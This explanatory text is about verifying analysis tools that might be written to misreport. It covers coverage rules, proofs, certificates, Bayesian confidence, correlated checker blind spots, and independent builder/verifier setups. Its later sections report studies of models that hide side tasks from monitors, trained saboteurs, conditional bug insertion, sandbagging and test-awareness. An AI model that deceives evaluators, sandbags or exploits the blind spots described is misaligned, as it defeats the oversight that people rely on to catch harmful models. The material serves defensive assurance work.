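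### Branches that no test reaches

A coverage program can list every branch that the tests never took. For each one, the tool's author has to supply an input that reaches it or show that no input can. The tester runs the supplied input and checks the tool's report. If nothing can reach the branch, the author deletes it.

In the scoring tool, line 7 is the only branch apart from the loops, and the three-unit network already exercises both outcomes because z is negative for unit 2 and positive for the other two. A larger tool might have dozens of unexplained branches, many of them for damaged files or unsupported layers. Explaining them takes time, and inputs that reach them can be hard to construct.

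This rule catches a trigger written as an ordinary branch, however rare the trigger is. Random tests can't reach such a branch, but the coverage program lists it as unreached. The rule can miss arithmetic that has the effect of a condition without any branch, or a calculation that is right for the tested values and wrong for others, so the reader still has to account for every operation.

### Proofs that compare two runs

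Some requirements limit what may influence the report. For example, two runs on the same weights must give the same report even if the model's name differs between them. Computer scientists call such a requirement an information-flow property. Pérez-Acle defines confidentiality in a similar way, requiring a program's published output to be the same for either value of the secret.

A metamorphic test can compare a few pairs of names. A proof can cover all pairs at once:

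1. Write out two copies of the program. Mark each input as "same" or "possibly different" between them.
2. Go through the lines in order. A value computed only from "same" values is also "same".
3. If a branch depends on a "possibly different" value, mark everything that the branch could change as "possibly different".
4. If the report is still "same" at the end, the marked difference can't affect it.

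This procedure can reject harmless programs. If a tool added the length of the model's name to a score and then subtracted it, the name would have no effect, but the procedure would still mark the score as "possibly different". An honest author can easily remove such steps. A larger limitation is that an information-flow proof about names can't rule out a tool that recognises its target by the weights, because the report has to depend on the weights.

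For the scoring tool, comparing two runs can close that gap too, because the tester can prove the metamorphic relations. To prove the outgoing-weight relation, for example, the tester multiplies unit k's outgoing weight by m in the second copy of the program and changes nothing else. Lines 4 to 8 never use the outgoing weights, so every z is the same in both copies. Line 9 then makes unit k's score m times as large and leaves the other scores unchanged, as the relation requires.

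The sum relation needs only one run. Line 9 produces aₖ · z for each unit, and by the formula for the network, these products add up to the output minus the output bias. Both relations therefore hold for every network. An earlier proof showed that only the correct scores satisfy both, so the scores are correct for every network, including the target. Tests could establish this only for the networks the tester tried.

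### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, so it catches mistakes that a person might make or overlook. The tester writes a specification, the author supplies the tool and a proof that it meets the specification, and the proof assistant checks the proof. The author doesn't have to be honest, because the proof assistant rejects any proof with a false step, however plausible the step looks.

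The scoring tool's one-sentence specification is that, for every network and input, entry k of the result equals aₖ · ReLU(wₖ · x + bₖ). An accepted proof that the tool meets this specification rules out every trigger that would make it deviate, including triggers so rare that no test would reach them. In the terms of Pérez-Acle's theorem, the tester accepts only programs that come with checkable evidence, so it rejects infinitely many correct programs that lack it.

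The proof can be far longer than the program, but the tester needs to read only the specification. It deserves great care, because if the tester forgot to rule out the hidden bias there, the proof assistant would certify the faulty tool from the first worked example. The tester should write the specification without help from the tool's author and try it on a few cases with known answers.

A proof about exact numbers doesn't automatically apply to a program that rounds, so the proof has to include a limit on the rounding error. The tester also has to trust the proof assistant, the compiler and the computer. Nobody has a specification that a proof could use for a question such as whether a model has a hidden aim.

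### Reports that carry their own evidence

A proof about the tool covers all its future reports. The tester can instead ask for evidence with each report and check it with a small program of their own, the verifier. The tool can then be long, fast and unreadable, because the tester trusts only the verifier. Program checkers also work on one answer at a time, but here the tool supplies evidence for each answer.

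Evidence is most valuable for claims that something never happens, because the tester can't confirm them by running a single input. If the claim is numerical and covers a limited range, the tool may be able to supply evidence that a simple program can verify.

Suppose the tool reports that the three-unit network's output never exceeds 14 when the first input is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. The verifier works out the most each unit could add to the output, treating the units separately, then sums these amounts and the output bias of 0.5.

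| Range of the second input number | Unit 1 adds at most | Unit 2 adds at most | Unit 3 adds at most | Output is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6 | 10 | −1 | 15.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | −1 | 14 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 2.5 | −2 | 7 |

For the whole range, this gives a limit of 15.5, which isn't enough to confirm the claim. The limit is too high because units 1 and 2 can't both reach their maximum on the same input. The tool therefore supplies a split of the range at 0.5 as evidence. The verifier confirms that the two halves cover the whole range and calculates limits of 14 and 7, so the claim is true. A dishonest tool could suggest a useless split, but then the verifier would not confirm the claim.

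Finding a good split may take a long search, but checking one takes a few multiplications. The amount of computation depends on how many pieces the evidence requires. Halving the range of each of 100 input numbers would produce 2^100 pieces, so this simple method doesn't extend to a large language model.

A dishonest tool can also report that it found no evidence either way. The tester should record such a case as "not analysed", never as "clean". Evron recommends the same for code reviewers that run out of time or return an unreadable answer.

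### When the tool is a trained network

All of this assumes that the tool's behaviour is written in its code. Some analysis tools are themselves trained networks, such as the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its program might be short, use no clock or network connection, and never receive a model's name. But its behaviour is in its weights, so an honest oracle and a dishonest one can run the same code, and a reader who understood every line would still know almost nothing about which answers the oracle will give.

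The rule about branches also stops being useful. Each ReLU unit acts as a branch that outputs either its input or zero. A layer with 10,000 units has up to 2^10,000 combinations of branches, and no author can explain them one by one. Inspecting the weights won't always reveal a hidden condition, because under cryptographic assumptions some networks have triggers that no efficient inspection can find.

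Ordinary code written by an AI system doesn't create this difficulty, so the tester should ask for it wherever it can do the job. If the tool needs a learned part, a linear probe that the tester trains themselves is a good candidate, because they can verify the fit directly.

A trained network can also search for evidence without giving the verdict. In the three-unit example, a network could have proposed the split at 0.5, and the verifier's arithmetic would have been just as reliable. But if the tester asks an activation oracle whether a model has a hidden aim, no small program can check the answer, so the tester has to rely on tests with planted behaviours, comparisons with other tools and direct experiments on the target.

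## How much confidence a passed suite earns

Without a proof that a tool is correct, the tester has to decide how far to rely on it from the tests it has passed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much a pass should change the tester's confidence. Suppose that before testing, the tester thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool is correct, an 18% chance that it contains an honest mistake, and a 2% chance that its author wrote it to misreport. A correct tool always passes the suite, and so does a deceptive one, because its author fitted it to the tests. A tool with an honest mistake passes 5% of the time.

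| Kind of tool | Before testing | Chance of passing | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 100% | 80% | 96.5% |
| Honest mistake | 18% | 5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Deliberate misreporting | 2% | 100% | 2% | 2.4% |

The products add up to 82.9%, the overall chance of a pass, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

The suite removes 95% of the mistaken tools and none of the deceptive ones. A correct tool is therefore 40 times as likely as a deceptive one both before and after the test. The probability of deception rises slightly because most of the mistaken tools, which were 18% of the total, are gone. Deceptive tools make up one in ten wrong tools before testing and about seven in ten of the wrong tools that pass. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because removing every mistaken tool would raise the chance that the tool is correct only to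 97.6%.

### A check that catches half the deceptive tools

Suppose the tester adds a check that a deceptive tool passes only half the time, such as a comparison with an unrelated author's tool. To keep the sum simple, assume that correct tools always pass it and that it removes no further mistakes. The product for deliberate misreporting falls from 2% to 1%, and a pass now leaves a 1.2% chance of deception. Other pass rates give very different answers:

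| Chance that a deceptive tool passes | Correct, after a pass | Deliberate misreporting, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.5% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 96.7% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 0.02% |

The tester sees the same pass in every row, but the remaining chance of deception varies by a factor of about a hundred.

Testers rarely know which row of the table applies to them. They can estimate the share of deceptive tools that pass by asking colleagues or a second AI system to write some and counting how many get through. If the checks catch all ten planted tools, the tester can be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about 26%, and only for tools like the planted ones. Whoever wrote the tool under test may be better at deception than whoever wrote the planted tools.

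The starting figure of 2% is a guess too. A tester who starts at 10% for deception and 72% for a correct tool would still put the chance of deception at 12% after the tool passes the original suite.

### Ten checks with one blind spot

If ten checks each catch half the deceptive tools independently, a deceptive tool passes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, and ten passes reduce the chance of deception to about 0.002%. But if all ten miss the same deceptive tools, a deceptive tool that passes one check passes the rest. The chance of deception then stays at 1.2%, the same as after one pass.

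Partial overlap is nearly as bad as complete overlap. Suppose 40% of deceptive tools exploit a blind spot common to all ten checks, and each check catches five in six of the remaining deceptive tools. Each check still catches half of all deceptive tools, but a tool that passes all ten still has a 1.0% chance of being deceptive.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from older work on software reliability to AI systems that write and check code:

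chance that a flaw escapes = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the builder tends to make flaws in the same cases where the checker misses them. Suppose the builder makes a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 82% of hard ones, the checker misses flaws at the same rates, and one task in ten is hard. Both rates average 10% across tasks, so if the failures were independent, 1% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. In this example 6.8% do, because most flaws are in hard tasks, where the checker usually misses them.

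Ghanem also proposes measuring a checker's independence from the builder by dividing its miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 suggests independence, and a higher ratio means that the two fail together. The ratio applies only to the pair tested, so a checker may be independent of one builder but not of another. A person who reads an AI checker's verdict before forming a view also loses some independence. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems that build, defend and attack software all fail together, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

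There is better evidence about AI systems that answer questions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on two-choice questions. If N judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The ten copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so the copies counted as 1.4 independent judges. Together they got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one copy, and 40 copies did no better. Errors of different companies' models had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten such models would count as 2.2 independent judges. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations. The formula for the number of independent judges describes how much averaging helps, so a tester can't use it to work out how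 often every check will miss the same misreport.

Using models from different companies is a weak guarantee that their errors will differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Having models write specifications in different formal languages also helps only modestly. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), this lowered the rate at which two wrong specifications agreed from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming problems and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

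Combining checks that work in different ways seems more promising than asking ten models to review the same file. Ghanem argues that proofs and conventional analysis programs, for the faults they cover, don't share a language model's blind spots. A tester might combine a proof about the code, an experiment on the target and a second tool.

### Independent assurance for software that AI agents build

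*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, October 2026) proposes a procedure for keeping a program's checks independent of its builder. One AI agent, the builder, writes the program, but its own tests never count as sufficient evidence. A separate AI agent, the verifier, writes the checks. A human approves what the verifier must demonstrate and decides whether to release the program.

Sion and April want the verifier to be independent in three respects:

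- **Technical:** it doesn't see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model.
- **Managerial:** the builder can't start, configure or stop it.
- **Incentive:** its objective doesn't depend on the builder's success.

Before any code exists, the human approves a Verification Contract, which lists falsifiable guarantees and the evidence required for each. The verifier writes tests from the specification alone and freezes them before reading the code. It then adds tests aimed at weaknesses in the code. If a test fails, the builder gets a counterexample but not the test. The final report lists what the verifier confirmed, what failed and what nobody checked. Sion and April leave out an overall trust score because they see no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence.

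One study tested part of this question on three small web-style services with 46 planted faults, running each service five times. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A fresh copy of the same model, working through both stages, caught 95.4%. It did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and tied on the other 34. A verifier from another company caught 85.1% and didn't do better than the same-model verifier on any fault. The study compared only one pair of models, so the second company's model may have been weaker at the task.

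This result supports giving the verifier a fresh start, but it doesn't show that a copy of the author is a safe judge of an untrusted tool. The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the verifiers never faced a fault that the builder had introduced, whether by accident or on purpose. The study also gave the verifiers the specification directly, without a contract or a final report, so it didn't test whether those documents are useful.

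The test program caused more trouble than the verifiers did. It couldn't run one common type of test and recorded each such test as a failure. Partly for this reason, the two-stage verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. They would still have done so in eight runs with the defect repaired. The defect was found because the builder objected to a counterexample. A tester should first run the whole suite on a tool known to be correct, because frequent false alarms make it tempting to dismiss a real failure.

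### Could the model have fooled its assessment?

AI companies face the same Bayesian problem when they assess their own models. An alignment assessment looks for harmful aims or behaviour, usually before release. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rests partly on what the company expected beforehand, what the assessment found, and the claim that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment. These correspond to the starting probability, the pass, and the chance that a deceptive model would pass.

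In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that last figure indirectly, by testing how well the model could keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long written reasoning, while earlier models succeeded in roughly none. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that the model couldn't hide a consistent harmful aim from the assessment.

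A model with a hidden aim might deliberately do badly on such tests, which would make this estimate too reassuring. Anthropic thinks that unlikely, partly because the rise in scores from one model to the next looks plausible, but doesn't rule it out. Hiding a side task from a monitor is also a different skill from writing a tool whose false scores are consistent with one another.

Planted faults give more direct evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. A researcher working with an AI auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. Even if the three were a random sample of saboteurs, catching all of them would be compatible with missing up to 63% of saboteurs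 in general.

In a later exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had used the same external memory file across several sessions. The assessment missed this behaviour, but the company's routine monitoring detected it. Anthropic had caught the misaligned models in its three earlier exercises, but in one of these an automated audit found only 7 of 10 planted quirks. One of the missed quirks was quietly doing poor research, which can look like ordinary weakness.

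Anthropic says the missed model fits its view that assessments provide more evidence about a harmful aim that affects most of a model's behaviour than about one that appears only in rare circumstances. An author that misreports on a single target resembles the second case, so a good assessment justifies lowering the starting 2% somewhat, but not skipping the checks on the target.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the assessment was, because the model might have recognised the tests and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that its confidence was partly based on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

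Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, drew a more limited conclusion about early versions of Opus 4.6. According to a passage from the model's system card that Ivanov quotes, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. A tester learns almost nothing from a pass if an aligned model and a deceptive one are about equally likely to pass. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates an extreme case with a version of Llama 3 that behaved like an aligned model under standard tests and followed a different policy elsewhere.

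### A written case for the scoring tool

An assurance case states a claim and gives the argument and evidence for it. It can also list, for each assumption, a finding that would make the tester stop relying on the tool. Here is an assurance case for the ten-line scoring tool, used on a target with one hidden layer.

The claim is that, apart from rounding, every score reported for this target on the 500 inputs in the release review equals the unit's outgoing weight times its activation.

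| Assumption | Evidence | Finding that would withdraw reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The code computes this formula for every network | A line-by-line reading and proofs of the sum and outgoing-weight relations | A violation beyond rounding, or a line that nobody can explain |
| The program that ran is the one people read | A reproducible build and a declared list of libraries | A rebuilt file that differs, or an undeclared library |
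| The tool received only weights and inputs | The tester's own loader and a sealed environment | A log showing access to a model name, stored file or network |
| The score answers the reviewers' question | Switching off the 20 highest-scored units one at a time | An output that changes by a different amount from the score |
| The checks can expose a dishonest tool | Planted deceptive versions by several writers | A planted version that passes every check |

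The tester should write the last column before seeing any results, for the same reason that Sion and April fix their contract before the code exists. It also helps to list the decisions that used the tool's reports, because those decisions come into doubt if a finding leads people to stop relying on the tool. The case needs another review whenever the library version, the target or the type of question changes.

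The first row would have no formula or proof for a tool that decides whether a model has a hidden aim. The tester would have to assume that the tool's accuracy on test models carries over to the target, and enter "not verified" if nothing supports that assumption. Such judgements can also change after publication. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

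### Leads and approvals

The confidence a tester needs depends on what they do with the report. Suppose acting on a wrong report is 40 times as bad as having to investigate the target by hand, and that a wrong tool always gives a wrong report. The tester should then rely on the tool only if its chance of being wrong is below 2.5%. In the Bayesian example, that chance is 3.5% if deceptive tools always pass and 2.3% if they pass half the time, so the decision depends on how often deceptive tools pass, which is the figure the tester knows least about. If acting on a wrong report is 1,000 times as bad, the chance must be below 0.1%. No row of the table meets that threshold, because honest mistakes alone leave a chance of about 1.1%.

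A tester can accept a much less reliable tool for finding leads than for approving a model. If the tool names 20 units as important, the tester switches off each one and measures the effect. A false lead wastes some time, but the tester draws conclusions from the experiment. When a tester uses the tool to approve a model, the evidence is often that the tool found nothing, and there may be no experiment to confirm that result.

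In the saboteur study, the AI auditor's overall summary and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, though, and the researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The auditor's leads helped to catch all three, but two would have got through if Anthropic had used its summary to approve models.

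Anthropic had a similar experience when it looked for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. An AI-run search led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three incidents. All three were real, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

A tool can also approve something by not flagging it, if the tester investigates only what the tool flags. The tester can guard against this by extending the random checks on live reports to items the tool did not flag, such as units with scores near zero. These checks would probably still miss a single deliberate omission.
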